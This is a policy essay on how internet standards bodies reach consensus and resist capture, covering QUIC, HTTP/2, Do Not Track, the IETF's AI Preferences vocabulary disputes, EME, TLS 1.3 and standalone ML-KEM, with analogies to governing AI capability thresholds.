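*Consensus in Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2024) describes two settlements from the IETF. One concerned QUIC, a protocol for carrying web traffic that hides much of what network operators used to see. Some operators wanted more information, but privacy advocates and many of the software's developers did not want to provide it. After long discussion and several proposals, they agreed on the "spin bit", a single bit that flips back and forth as data travels between two computers, letting an observer estimate the delay. Implementing it is optional. Neither side was enthusiastic, but both accepted the standard.

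The other settlement was in HTTP/2, a major revision of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The group went back and forth on a few issues before realising that it did not know enough to make an informed choice. It still needed a decision to finish the protocol, so the participants agreed to toss a coin and abide by the result. They had consensus on how to choose, but not on which option was better. A coin toss is sensible when either option would do and delay is harmful, but it would be a poor way to set a capability threshold if one option could leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

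Nottingham has also seen consensus fail in several ways. If a group in effect requires everyone to agree, one stubborn person can stop the work. The IETF guards against this by letting chairs go ahead once the group understands the reason for the disagreement. W3C chairs can also proceed despite dissent, but Nottingham warns that a group may still get stuck because people are reluctant to record dissent or afraid of triggering a Formal Objection.

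Chairs sometimes treat a poll as a decision, so a minority with a good argument can lose. They can also mistake silence for agreement. A quiet mailing list may mean that everyone agrees or that nobody has read the message, so Nottingham recommends giving proper notice and having the chair check at several points that people are engaged.

Consensus by exhaustion happens when a group keeps looking for perfect agreement until most people get tired and leave. The people who stay then decide, and they tend to have the most invested in the outcome. This is a particular worry when large companies take part, because they can pay people to keep arguing, while volunteers usually have other jobs.

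### What commercial conflict costs

In *Standard Setting Committees*, the economist Simcoe (2010) tried to measure how much commercial conflict slows agreement. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2012. Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups had received between 1993 and 2003. The main sample contains the 2,601 drafts, from 249 groups, that were revised at least once. As the internet became commercial during those years, the private sector's share of IETF participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

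For each draft, Simcoe calculated what share of the email domains on the working group's mailing list over the previous year ended in .com or .net. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. A higher share should mean more companies with products at stake, and so more reason to fight over the result.

But companies may also be drawn to harder technical problems, which would take longer even without conflict. Simcoe therefore compared standards with RFCs that only give information or report an experiment. Both kinds of document go through the same publication process, often in the same group, but only standards carry the IETF's endorsement. If groups with more companies were slower mainly with standards, conflict over the endorsement was a better explanation than a cause such as technical difficulty, which would probably slow both kinds of document equally.

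Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. That share grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of 234 days, or about eight months. The average standard in the sample took 774 days, and the average non-standard RFC took 595. The effect was larger for standards close to the applications people use, where the technology was changing faster. Drafts by academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others, perhaps because those authors were less able or willing to make concessions.

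A possible flaw is that authors might turn a contested standard into an informational document to avoid the dispute. Simcoe checked for this by counting words such as MUST and SHOULD in the first version of each draft, as a sign of whether its authors originally meant it to be a standard.

Companies may also read a standard more carefully when their products will depend on it, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Careful reading would delay standards more than informational documents, just as self-interested stalling would, so the comparison cannot fully separate the two. Simcoe's model also allows for useful delay, since a group that waits may find a better design. The eight months are therefore good evidence that commercial interest slows agreement, but some of that time may have improved the standards.

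### Who could chair a dispute over an AI term

Rough consensus depends heavily on the chair. A chair must know the subject well enough to tell a serious objection from a preference, and must explain the decision so that the losing side can check the reasoning. Under the 2026 draft, chairs should not judge consensus on their own proposals, but leave that to another chair or the area director.

Nobody had this role in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where OpenAI interpreted its own policy. Suppose several companies, evaluators and governments tried to agree on how much help with a biological weapon counts as "real" help. A chair from an AI company could understand the arguments, but the company might have to delay a product if the threshold were low. That wouldn't necessarily disqualify them, since many IETF chairs also work for companies with an interest in the result. But it would be a problem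 if all the chairs came from AI developers.

An evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research could chair the group, since it has the expertise and does not sell the models. But if the group is choosing between that evaluator's test and someone else's, a different chair would have to decide whether the group has agreed.

A government institute can also handle secrets. Under rough consensus, a chair can set aside an objection that nobody can explain. But a biologist who thinks a threshold is too high may be unable to explain why in public without describing how to make a weapon. An official with a security clearance could hear the evidence privately and report whether it was convincing. The other participants would have to trust that report, though, and people from other countries might not.

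The most workable arrangement is probably two chairs, one from a government institute and one an academic with no financial ties to any developer, with a separate panel to hear appeals. If the evidence were secret, some panel members would also need clearance to see it. Otherwise, an appeal would only test whether the chairs had followed the procedure.

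## Do Not Track and AI Preferences: defining terms when interests conflict

By comparing designs, a standards body can answer an objection that a format will run slowly on cheap phones. It is harder to answer a company that objects because a definition would reduce its revenue, since the company may be right, and others may want the definition for that reason. Two standards bodies have faced such objections. The W3C worked from 2011 to 2019 on Do Not Track, a signal that let people ask websites not to track them. The IETF has worked since 2025 on AI Preferences, signals that let websites ask AI companies not to use their pages in certain ways. Both found it much easier to design a signal than to agree on what it meant.

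### What Do Not Track asked for

When someone opens a newspaper's website, the browser also fetches advertisements, buttons and measurement scripts from other companies. Those companies can recognise the browser, usually by a cookie, a small identifier stored on the user's device. A company with advertisements on thousands of sites can therefore build a history of what one person reads and buys.

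Do Not Track was a line that a browser could add to each request it sent. The user could ask the recipient not to track them (`DNT: 1`) or accept tracking (`DNT: 0`), and a missing line meant that the user had expressed no preference. The signal did not block tracking, so it had an effect only if the recipient chose to comply.

American consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission for a Do Not Track list in 2007, modelled on the register that lets people refuse telemarketing calls. The Commission's staff endorsed a browser-based version in December 2010, and Mozilla added a Do Not Track signal to Firefox a few months later. In September 2011 the W3C set up the Tracking Protection Working Group, which brought together browser makers, advertising companies, privacy advocates and academics. The group planned two documents, one specifying the signal and the other what a company had to do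 on receiving it.

Nick Doty, who worked with the group as W3C staff, later studied it in the dissertation *Enacting Privacy in Internet Standards* (2020). In a 2013 article, Doty and Deirdre Mulligan had already described such work as making "techno-policy standards", and the group's second document was mostly policy.

### Rival meanings of "tracking" and "party"

For a long time, the group did not decide whether to define "tracking" at all. Advertising companies mostly wanted the signal to limit how they used data. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of trade associations, already ran an opt-out that worked this way. When a person opted out, member companies would stop using their browsing history to choose advertisements, but could still collect it for purposes such as market research.

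Privacy advocates used "do not target" to describe a rule that would stop targeted ads but still allow data collection. They wanted to limit collection itself, because a stored browsing history can leak or a government can demand it, even if nobody uses it to target ads. Advertisers replied that their revenue paid for free websites, and that they needed some records to bill clients and detect fraud. They also argued that strict limits would favour large companies such as Google and Facebook, which people visit directly, over smaller companies that only appear on other people's sites.

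This last argument made the definition of "party" important, because the rules would fall mainly on third parties, the companies a user had not meant to deal with. Many companies preferred to define a party by common ownership, while advocates preferred to define it by what users would expect, perhaps based on the brand. Under an ownership test, Facebook and Instagram became a single party when Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, even for users who did not know about the purchase.

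The W3C's final compliance document combines the tests. A party can include several companies if they share owners or controllers and have "a group identity that is easily discoverable by a user". A link to a list of affiliates is enough to meet the second condition, but few people will read such a list, so the compromise is closer to the ownership test.

The final definition of tracking covers "the collection of data regarding a particular user's activity across multiple distinct contexts" and keeping, using or sharing data from that activity outside the context where it arose. A context is a set of pages or other resources controlled by one party or jointly by several. So a newspaper can record which of its own articles someone reads without tracking them, but an advertising company tracks them if it combines those records with their visits to a shoe shop's website. If the newspaper and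 the shop belong to one group with a discoverable list of affiliates, the group can combine the same records without tracking anyone.

A company that complied with Do Not Track could still keep some data for four purposes: limiting how often a person saw an advertisement, keeping financial records, security and debugging. In October 2012 the Direct Marketing Association had proposed adding marketing to the list, which would have made the signal largely pointless.

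### Who had turned the signal on?

In February 2012 the DAA promised at a White House event that its members would honour a browser signal. The DAA meant this for people who deliberately switched the signal on, and expected them to be a minority. At the end of May, Microsoft announced that its next browser, Internet Explorer 10, would have Do Not Track on by default.

Microsoft could argue that most people never change their settings, so a default is the only protection they are likely to get. The advertisers answered that they had agreed to respect users' choices, and that a default was Microsoft's choice. The group's draft supported the advertisers on this point, since it required the signal to reflect the user's own preference.

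A website that received `DNT: 1` could not tell whether the user or the browser maker had set it. If it ignored every such signal from Internet Explorer 10, it also ignored the people who would have chosen the setting themselves. In September 2012 Roy Fielding, an editor of the W3C specification, changed the standard configuration of Apache, a widely used web server, to discard the signal from that browser. Other Apache developers later reversed the change. The DAA told its members that they did not have to honour signals set by a browser maker, and Yahoo announced that it would ignore Microsoft's. Microsoft stopped turning the setting on by default in 2015.

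### The departures of 2013

The W3C brought in Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, as a co-chair in November 2012. To settle disputed points, the chairs asked for written objections to each option and chose the one with the weakest objections. In July 2013 they rejected a proposal to replace the group's existing draft with an industry text from the DAA's side, partly because that text would have let companies collect much the same data as before.

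Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of the strongest advocates of limits on collection, resigned on 30 July because he saw no prospect of agreement. Swire left in August to join President Obama's review of surveillance. The DAA, which wanted the opposite result from Mayer, withdrew on 17 September for a similar reason, complaining that after two years the group still hadn't agreed on the most basic issues.

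Those who stayed finished the signal first, which became a candidate for standardisation in 2015, and then the compliance rules, which became one in 2016. Neither became a W3C Recommendation. The group closed in January 2019 and published both as Notes, which are not standards. According to the note on the signal, there had "not been sufficient deployment of these extensions" to go further, and there was no sign that browsers or advertising companies planned to support them.

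By then many browsers had been sending the signal for years, but the recipients' half of the system was missing. A 2013 California law required sites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, but a site could comply by stating that it did not respond.

### Global Privacy Control

In 2020 a group of publishers, browser makers and researchers released a successor, Global Privacy Control. The browser again adds one line to each request, this time `Sec-GPC: 1`. Users send it to ask a site not to sell their personal data or share it with other companies. California's privacy law defines "sell" and "share", and the state's regulations require businesses to treat such a signal as a valid opt-out.

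California's attorney general enforced the rule. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations that included ignoring the signal. Colorado has required businesses to honour Global Privacy Control since July 2024, and several other states have similar rules. From January 2027 California will also require browsers to offer an opt-out signal.

Colorado's rules prohibit a browser that comes with a device from having the signal on by default, but they treat installing a browser marketed for its privacy protection as a choice to send the signal.

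The new signal covers less than Do Not Track did, because a company may still collect data for its own use, and its legal effect depends on where the user lives. But companies do act on it, and its designers never had to get the advertising industry to agree on what "tracking" means.

### What AI Preferences is for

Many websites depend on visitors who see advertisements or buy subscriptions. Search engines copy a site's pages with programs called crawlers and send visitors in return. AI companies crawl the same pages to train models and answer questions, but people who get an answer from a chatbot may never visit the site. Martin Thomson, an editor of the group's main draft, explains in *aipref update* that AI can replace a site's work while adding to its costs. AI can also give people better answers, and Thomson does not think the change is all bad.

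Website owners can already use a robots.txt file to ask particular crawlers to stay away. But they have to know each crawler's name and purpose, and new crawlers keep appearing. If a crawler gathers pages for both search and AI training, owners cannot use robots.txt to allow one use and refuse the other.

The IETF chartered its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 to let sites state in common terms how they want their content used. A site that wanted to appear in search results but not in training data could publish `train-ai=n, search=y`. The group's charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, excludes enforcing the preferences and auditing what AI companies do with them. Mark Nottingham, one of the group's two chairs, has written about how consensus fails.

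### Four attempts at "AI training"

*AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, July 2025) defined AI as computer systems or algorithms "trained to accomplish a task", and AI training as training AI or machine learning models. Within AI training, a narrower category covered models that can generate text, images or other content. The broad category included email spam filters and arguably weather models, since no sharp line separates AI from older statistical methods.

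A spam filter, which only sorts messages, is a useful test of how the definition has changed since.

| Date | Wording of the training category | Does training a spam filter count? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | "The act of training machine learning models or artificial intelligence" | Yes |
| October 2025 | "using an asset to train or fine-tune a foundation model" | Only if it is built from a foundation model |
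| April 2026 | "using an asset in the production or refinement of an AI model" | Yes |
| September 2026 | "Using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model" | No |

An "asset" is a page or other digital file, and a foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks.

The third wording came from a meeting in Toronto. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), participants first dropped "large" from the description of the models, because nobody could say how large a model had to be. They also dropped the definitions of "AI" and "machine learning", which they thought the vocabulary did not need. That left less to argue about, but the new wording still relied on the phrase "AI model", so anyone with a borderline system would have had to decide what that meant.

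The Toronto participants considered whether to cover only generative models or AI models in general. Some feared a bait and switch, in which a company trains a model for some other purpose and later uses it to generate content. In a poll, participants strongly preferred the broader option. EDRLab, a digital publishing organisation that took part, reported that the group seemed to have reached consensus on it because limiting the category to generative or foundation models had proved impossible.

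Five months later, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) restored the limit, restricting the category to generative models and excluding any model used only for other tasks, even if it could generate content. A company might honestly train such a model to sort documents, then decide a year later to have it write them. The exclusion would no longer apply, but the company would already have trained the model.

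The September wording also mentions "learned parameters", the numbers that training adjusts, although the Toronto meeting had agreed to avoid the term because it could create loopholes. Some methods leave a model's original numbers unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. I think this should count as a way to "modify the learned parameters" of the model, since the additional numbers change what it produces, but a company with a reason to read the phrase narrowly could argue that it doesn't.

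### "AI use" disappears and returns

Training was easier to define than "AI use", another category in the July 2025 draft, which covered giving a page to a trained model as input. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) describes the dispute over "AI use" in detail. Open Future, a European policy organisation, is not neutral, because the draft grew out of its proposal and Paul Keller, the other editor, works there.

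Publishers wanted the category because AI answers based on their current pages could replace visits to those pages. Many also thought it was too late to do much about training and that they had more leverage over the use of new material. At the Toronto meeting, their supporters added that a wrong answer can damage the source it names. Their example was "Frankenstein recipes", which a model combines from several sites.

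The opponents, who included people concerned with accessibility and research as well as AI developers, thought the category was far too broad. A blind reader might use AI to describe the pictures on a page, and another reader might use it to translate the text. Copyright law has never given publishers control over everything people do with a published page, and the opponents did not want a technical standard to expand that control.

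The preferences were voluntary, but that did not reassure the opponents. The EU had already included a commitment to follow robots.txt in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and they argued that a later law could do the same for "AI use". The editors added examples of good reasons to ignore a preference, including accessibility, scholarship and preservation, but Open Future saw no noticeable effect on the opposition.

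On 8 August 2025 the chairs told the editors to temporarily remove the term because they saw no path to consensus. Open Future accepted that this made sense, but warned that a vocabulary without the term would largely match what AI developers wanted and might push publishers to refuse all automated processing except search.

Removing the term did not keep the work on schedule. In September the chairs issued a working group last call, and several participants raised fundamental objections. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) singles out the objection that AI is a technique, not a purpose. By this argument, stating whether a company may use AI on a page is like stating whether it may use the programming language Python. Publishers should instead say what they want a page used for and leave the choice of tools to programmers.

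### From inputs to outputs

The group met in Zürich soon afterwards and tried to define uses by what a system outputs, mostly regardless of what happens inside it. According to Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting*, "AI output" would cover using a page to generate anything an AI system presents to its clients. "Search" would be a special case in which the output links to the page and quotes it word for word.

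A separate category for search suited search engines, which use AI to rank pages and train models to do it. If a site refused all AI and a search company complied, the site's pages might rank badly or vanish from the results. With the separate category, publishers could refuse AI summaries and still appear as links. Participants could not agree to call the category "search", so during the meeting they called it "Lederhosen".

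Thomson soon found a difficulty with outputs. A search engine can use a page for ranking and then show only its title. But when a chatbot uses a page for internal reasoning, it passes its conclusions to whatever writes the answer, and those conclusions may contain information from the page. The company running the chatbot therefore could not easily promise that the page had stayed out of the output.

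In Montreal in November, participants criticised the proposal from several sides. IETF minutes record Thomson asking how anyone would test whether a company had respected a preference. Alissa Cooper, a former chair of the IETF, suggested that a site owner could ask "did my stuff end up in that output". This test may work when a chatbot repeats an unusual phrase, but not when it paraphrases a fact that appears on fifty sites. Engineers also need a rule they can apply before the chatbot generates an answer.

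According to IETF (2026) minutes, the chairs had removed many of the contested terms by March 2026 and were aiming for a minimal first version. But "AI use" had returned by September. In that month's draft, Keller and Thomson write that their categories describe observable outcomes and try to avoid the internal details of systems. This is true of search, which they define by its links and excerpts. The other two categories again depend on internal details, because nobody outside a company can watch it modify a model's parameters or give a page to a model as input.

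The search category also takes precedence over the others. If a site allows search and refuses training, a search company may still train models on its pages, provided it uses those models only for search.

The group told the IETF's leadership that it would finish in August 2026, a year later than first planned, but it missed that date too. The September draft carries a notice that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS", in whole or in part.

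### Does a link count as "directly" provided?

The new definition of "AI use" excludes any page "directly provided by the user". This exclusion is meant to protect someone who gives a document to a translation tool. Keller and Thomson note that the group has not decided whether giving the tool a link to a page counts as providing it directly.

Suppose a reader wants a summary of a newspaper article, and the newspaper has refused AI use. If the reader pastes the text into a chatbot, the reader has plainly provided it, so the newspaper's preference does not apply. If the reader asks for the latest news on a subject and the chatbot finds the article, the reader has provided only a question, so the preference applies. If the reader pastes a link, the reader chooses the article but the chatbot's company fetches it.

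One reason to treat the link like the copied text is that the reader asked for that particular page. A browser also fetches a page when someone enters its address, and nobody thinks the browser company has used the article for its own purposes. Treating the two differently would also be hard on people who can't easily copy text, including some disabled users. EDRLab, which represents publishers' interests, thought that making a personal translation tool check every document for permission would be a nightmare.

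Publishers reply that the newspaper loses the visit either way, and now also has to serve a request from an AI company. In Toronto, a participant worried that users could bypass a site's controls by pasting links. Nate Hake, who runs a travel blog, sent three scenarios to the mailing list at the end of August, and in October asked why the group was protecting "non-consensual" use, as the subject lines in the IETF (2026) archive show.

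A rule that links always count would have odd results. A user could give an AI agent five hundred links, or give it one link to a newspaper's front page and ask it to read everything there. In the second case, the user has named one page and the agent has chosen the rest. A rule that links never count would be just as odd, because the user could avoid it by opening the article and copying the text.

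I think the most defensible rule is that a link counts only for the page it names, not for anything the system reaches from there. A developer can implement that rule because the software has a record of which addresses the user typed. The rule would still permit the list of five hundred links, which seems tolerable if a person compiled the list but much less so if another program did. The group would then have to decide who counts as a user, a question it already faced in Zürich when it could not agree whether output sent to another program counted as output.

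### Four companies go ahead

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic posted *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF. It lets a site use a few ordinary lines in robots.txt to refuse AI training by every crawler. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would support it. Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that if the largest companies deploy it, it may become the usual way to opt out whatever the working group decides.

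The companies have a reasonable case. Kelley's draft borrows the working group's definition of AI training, which is close to settled. The IETF has always valued running code, and many existing crawlers could read the draft's signal with little change. Sites would get something useful without waiting for an argument about chatbots to end.

Cooper objects to what the four companies left out. The group had also mostly agreed, provisionally, on a definition of search, and two of the companies run nearly all of the web search market. The four could have offered sites a simple way to allow search and refuse training, but they did not. The draft also doesn't cover AI use, which publishers now tend to care about more.

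As with Do Not Track, the companies have a shared signal before they have agreed on what it means, and they will not all apply it in the same way. At Google, it will also cover grounding in Gemini, which means giving the model retrieved pages to base its answers on (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). A site that uses the signal to refuse training will therefore also refuse part of "AI use" at Google, whether or not it wants to.

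### Why agreement was so hard

In their November 2025 slides, the IETF's *AI Preferences*, the AI Preferences chairs drew attention to newcomers. They described apparent convergence at a meeting in Brussels that April, followed by the arrival of many new participants and the failed last call. But they also acknowledged that the strength of the disagreement had not been apparent in Brussels. The newcomers probably exposed a conflict more than they caused one, since publishers and AI companies already had opposing interests. They did expose it late, after the group had promised a date. Do Not Track failed even though the main opponents were present for most of the argument.

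Some participants could also do well without an agreed definition. When Do Not Track stalled, advertisers could keep following their own programme, although browser makers later began to block many trackers. Until "AI use" has an agreed meaning, publishers have no common signal for refusing it, and AI companies can keep using their pages to answer questions. This suggests that some participants had an incentive to delay, but it does not show that anyone stalled on purpose. Librarians and accessibility advocates, who do not sell chatbots, raised many of the same objections as the AI companies.

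Publishers had alternatives too. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes rival vocabularies that appeared while the IETF was slow, including one from the network company Cloudflare and another from a collective supported mainly by American online publishers. A publisher that can already use terms it likes has less reason to accept a compromise.

I think the expectation of law did the most damage, though in different ways in the two cases. With Do Not Track, the threat of legislation helped persuade advertisers to negotiate. Congress passed no such law, and as the threat faded, advertisers risked less by leaving. With AI Preferences, the possibility of a law makes participants afraid to agree to a broad term. Their fear is reasonable, because Keller and Thomson's draft is explicitly meant for places where a preference creates legal obligations as well as places where it does not. Open Future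 responds that regulators can adopt one term without the rest, as the EU's code did by referring only to training. But the IETF cannot guarantee that future codes will do the same.

If the preferences were certain to remain voluntary, a company that disliked "AI use" could ignore it, and the opponents would have much less to argue about. But they are negotiating with a future law in mind, and no legislator is taking part who could tell them what it might contain.

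Global Privacy Control avoided a dispute over definitions because California had already decided what businesses must not do with personal data. A legislature can impose a definition on companies that would lose by it, while a voluntary body needs them to keep participating. California's SB 53 imposes only some of the definitions needed for AI safety, since it leaves each developer to set its own capability thresholds. If developers tried to agree on a common threshold, they would be negotiating over words that could increase their own legal duties, as the AI Preferences group is doing.

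## Capture: how large firms and governments influence standards

A voluntary standards body needs large companies because they employ many of the experts and make the products that will use the standard. This gives the companies influence, and people who dislike a result sometimes complain that a company or government has "captured" the body. People who lose an argument can easily make this accusation, so it helps to know what evidence would disprove it.

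### What counts as capture

Capture occurs when an interested party controls a standards process and uses that control to bend the result away from the purpose of the process. A company that controls a working group and uses that control to produce what users need has too much power, but it has not captured the group in this sense. A group that chooses a bad design by mistake has not been captured either.

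Suppose a chipmaker's engineers write most of a working group's drafts, and the group adopts a message format that runs fastest on that company's chips. The group may have chosen that format simply because the company did most of the work. If so, the mailing list should show that its engineers wrote and tested more than anyone else, and that outsiders' objections got proper answers.

The company's engineers may also know more than the others. If so, experts with nothing to gain should accept the engineers' reasons, independent tests should confirm the format's advantages, and the company's weaker proposals should fail.

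Alternatively, the group may have preferred a different format until the company announced that its chips would never support it. Evidence for this would be that the group changed its mind after the announcement without any new technical argument.

If a company has captured a standards group, the chairs might ignore serious objections, or enforce a rule against critics but waive it for the company's staff. The group might also drop a goal from its charter solely for the company's convenience. A useful test is whether the company's argument would have won if a small firm had made it.

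Refusal can amount to capture when a company can block any design it dislikes and does so for its own benefit. But if it refuses because the design is insecure, everyone may benefit.

### Who writes the drafts

*The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) has the best measurements of influence at the IETF. The researchers mapped who replied to whom in 2.1 million emails that about 45,000 people sent to IETF mailing lists between 2000 and 2019. They measured a person's influence by how often the shortest chain of replies between two other people ran through that person.

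The most influential tenth of mailing-list participants sent about 44% of the emails. They also wrote between 32% and 42% of all drafts each year from 2010 to 2019. Most people on the lists never write a draft, so the draft figure does not mean that a tenth of authors wrote that share.

Many leading draft authors also worked for the same few organisations. Khare and colleagues separately ranked authors by their position in the network of people who write drafts together. Of the 915 authors in the top fifth from 2015 to 2019, 342 worked for ten organisations, and about 250 worked for the network equipment makers Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper.

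Working groups adopted only 17% of the 11,632 drafts in one part of the study. They were more likely to adopt a draft if its authors were influential on the mailing lists or if one of them worked for Cisco, AT&T or Juniper, and less likely if one worked for China Mobile. But employers predicted adoption only weakly. A model using only the authors' affiliations scored 0.605, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

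Capture or expertise could explain these results equally well. Cisco may get more drafts adopted because chairs defer to it, or because it hires people who know what a working group will accept. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to compare drafts of similar quality from different employers, perhaps by having experts rate the drafts' quality without seeing the authors' names.

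Influence has also spread out somewhat. In 2000 to 2004, removing the most influential 5% of participants would have cut the largest connected group of correspondents by more than half. By 2015 to 2019, the same effect required removing about 15%. But newcomers took increasingly long to reach the top tenth. *An Empirical Analysis of the Internet Engineering Task Force with Computational Methods* (Perkins, 2024) reports that the median time from first draft to RFC rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2022. A process that takes more than three years favours people whose employers will pay them to see it through.

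Xavier and colleagues found that large companies supplied 69% of W3C members' representatives in mid-2024, and that organisations based in the United States supplied 66%. They also found that large companies were the only sector whose members clearly shared interests, judging by the groups each organisation joined. A group on web advertising was especially popular among these companies.

Xavier and colleagues leave open the possibility that small organisations can influence standards. The W3C's groups mostly work on separate subjects, and 91% of the organisations in the largest groups sent most of their people to a single subject. A university that cares about maps may therefore have real influence in the group on spatial data, even though Google has far more people at the W3C overall. The university would have a harder time in the groups on advertising and privacy, where the browser makers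 concentrate.

### Who stays away

Counting participants leaves out the people who never joined or soon gave up. The anthropologist Corinne Cath, who has studied the IETF's culture, argues that its formal openness hides other barriers. Bucknall and colleagues cite her description of "confrontational working practices" that exclude non-profit organisations. Someone who represents blind users, for example, may know what is wrong with a design but be unwilling to argue the point with a dozen combative engineers.

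Perkins reports that, in IETF emails, well-connected participants wrote less formally and more sociably than others, but could also be more forceful. Working group chairs tended to be collaborative, so the problem may lie more in the discussions they manage than in the chairs themselves.

An unfriendly culture makes capture harder to detect. Under rough consensus, a group must address every objection that someone raises, but if the people who would have objected have left, the record will appear to show agreement. The culture itself is not capture, since nobody has to control it or benefit from it on purpose.

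### Copy protection in the browser

The W3C's most bitter argument over capture was about Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which lets a web page play copy-protected video by passing it to decryption software in the browser. Before EME, film services relied on plug-ins such as Flash and Silverlight. Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed EME in 2012, and the major browsers supported it well before the W3C finished the standard.

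The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, joined the W3C and opposed EME, mainly on legal grounds. American law prohibits bypassing copy protection, even for some otherwise lawful purposes, so a company might sue a researcher who took apart a browser's decryption software and published a security flaw. The makers of new browsers would also need permission from a company that supplied such software.

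As a compromise, the EFF proposed that the W3C could publish EME if its members promised not to use that law against people doing otherwise legitimate work, such as security research. The EFF modeled this on the W3C's patent policy, under which members promise not to charge for patents that a standard needs. The members could not agree on the promise, and in July 2017 Tim Berners-Lee, who then had the final decision as the W3C's director, approved EME without it. He argued that the W3C could not stop film companies from using copy protection, and that users were safer with it inside a browser than in a separate app or plug-in.

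The EFF found enough support to force a members' vote, the first appeal of its kind at the W3C. Of the 185 members who took part, 108 supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. The W3C published EME as a Recommendation on 18 September 2017, and the EFF resigned the same day.

The W3C's vote to standardise EME does little to disprove capture, because most W3C members are companies, and the users and researchers whom the EFF wanted to protect had no vote unless they belonged to a member organisation. But the decision isn't good evidence of capture either, because browsers already supported EME and a refusal by the W3C would have changed little.

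The failure of the compromise, which would have had members give up the right to sue security researchers, is more suspicious because nobody needs that right to play a film. The W3C already asked members to give up legal rights over patents, which weakens the defence that a technical body should not make such demands. If capture occurred, it was probably here, where some members kept a legal power that users had reason to fear.

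### Banks and TLS 1.3

The banking industry, despite its power, lost a dispute at the IETF over Transport Layer Security (TLS). Many banks record the encrypted traffic that reaches their own servers so they can look for fraud and find faults. With older versions of TLS, a monitoring device with a copy of the server's long-term key could decrypt all of this traffic. A thief who stole the key could do the same, even with traffic recorded years earlier. For TLS 1.3, the working group removed the method that made this possible and required computers to agree on a temporary key for each connection.

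In September 2016, when TLS 1.3 was nearly finished, an American banking association asked the IETF group designing it to keep the old method of exchanging keys. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson answered that the aim was a more secure internet, and that the banks had come very late. Some engineers then proposed a compromise in which a server would keep reusing a key meant to be temporary and give a copy to its monitoring device. A later version of the proposal would have required the user's software to agree. In March 2018 the group had no consensus to continue with the proposal, and the IETF published TLS 1.3 that August without it.

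Opponents of the feature had cited the IETF's policy on wiretapping. A bank that monitors its own servers is not wiretapping under that policy's definition, because the bank is the recipient and knows about the monitoring. The opponents' better argument was that the same feature would work for a government that had obtained the key from a hosting company.

Browser makers and security researchers had more people in the group, so the banks could describe the outcome as capture. But the opponents gave their reasons in public, and those reasons matched the protocol's purpose of keeping traffic secret. The banks also got a full hearing, although it took them more than a year to get one.

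The engineers then found another body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). In October 2018 ETSI published a variant called Enterprise TLS, in which servers reuse keys as the engineers had proposed. Ordinary browsers can connect to such servers unchanged. After the IETF objected to the name, ETSI renamed the variant Enterprise Transport Security. So the IETF could keep the feature out of its own standard and protect the name "TLS", but could not stop companies from using the feature or other bodies from endorsing it.

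### Standalone ML-KEM

In the most serious current dispute, critics accuse a government of influencing the IETF. The usual methods for agreeing on a secret key would fail against a large quantum computer. ML-KEM, a newer method, should withstand one. NIST, the American standards agency, published it in August 2024 after an international competition.

Most of the engineers involved want to combine ML-KEM with an older method for now. An attacker then has to break both, so the combination, called a hybrid, stays safe if someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM before quantum computers arrive. The argument is over a separate draft on using ML-KEM alone in TLS.

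The US National Security Agency (NSA) does not require hybrids for the government systems it oversees, and companies that supply those systems want a standalone option. Critics remember that NIST once standardised a random number generator, Dual EC, that the NSA had very probably designed with a back door. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein has argued against the draft in a long series of posts on cr.yp.to, which reached *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026) in August. In the first post, he asked whether an attacker could "simply purchase" the standardisation of weakened cryptography.

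In April 2025 the chairs of the TLS working group asked the group whether to adopt a non-hybrid draft, and two weeks later they declared consensus to adopt it. One of the three chairs, who had helped write the draft, had stood aside. Bernstein (2025), in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, argued that the chairs had got both the procedure and the conclusion wrong.

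Bernstein's complaint took months to get an answer on its substance. Paul Wouters, the area director responsible for the group, refused to process it in June. One reason was an email filter that might require people writing to Bernstein to agree to pay $250. Another was a paragraph in which Bernstein rejected the IETF's right to modify contributions. On 1 October, the IESG's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) found that the paragraph was a valid reason to refuse the complaint but the email filter was not. It denied the appeal without considering whether the group had reached consensus. Bernstein appealed again, and on 31 October the IESG (2025) asked Wouters to answer that question.

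Wouters ruled in the chairs' favor. According to his ruling (IETF mailing list archive, 2025), 23 of the 30 participants supported adoption, six opposed it and one was ambivalent. Supporters mainly wanted to serve customers who follow NIST's standards, and some thought one method would be simpler than two. Opponents replied that a hybrid adds almost no overhead, and that outsiders would read an RFC as the IETF's approval. Wouters answered that companies were already using standalone ML-KEM, so an RFC would at least let the IETF attach warnings.

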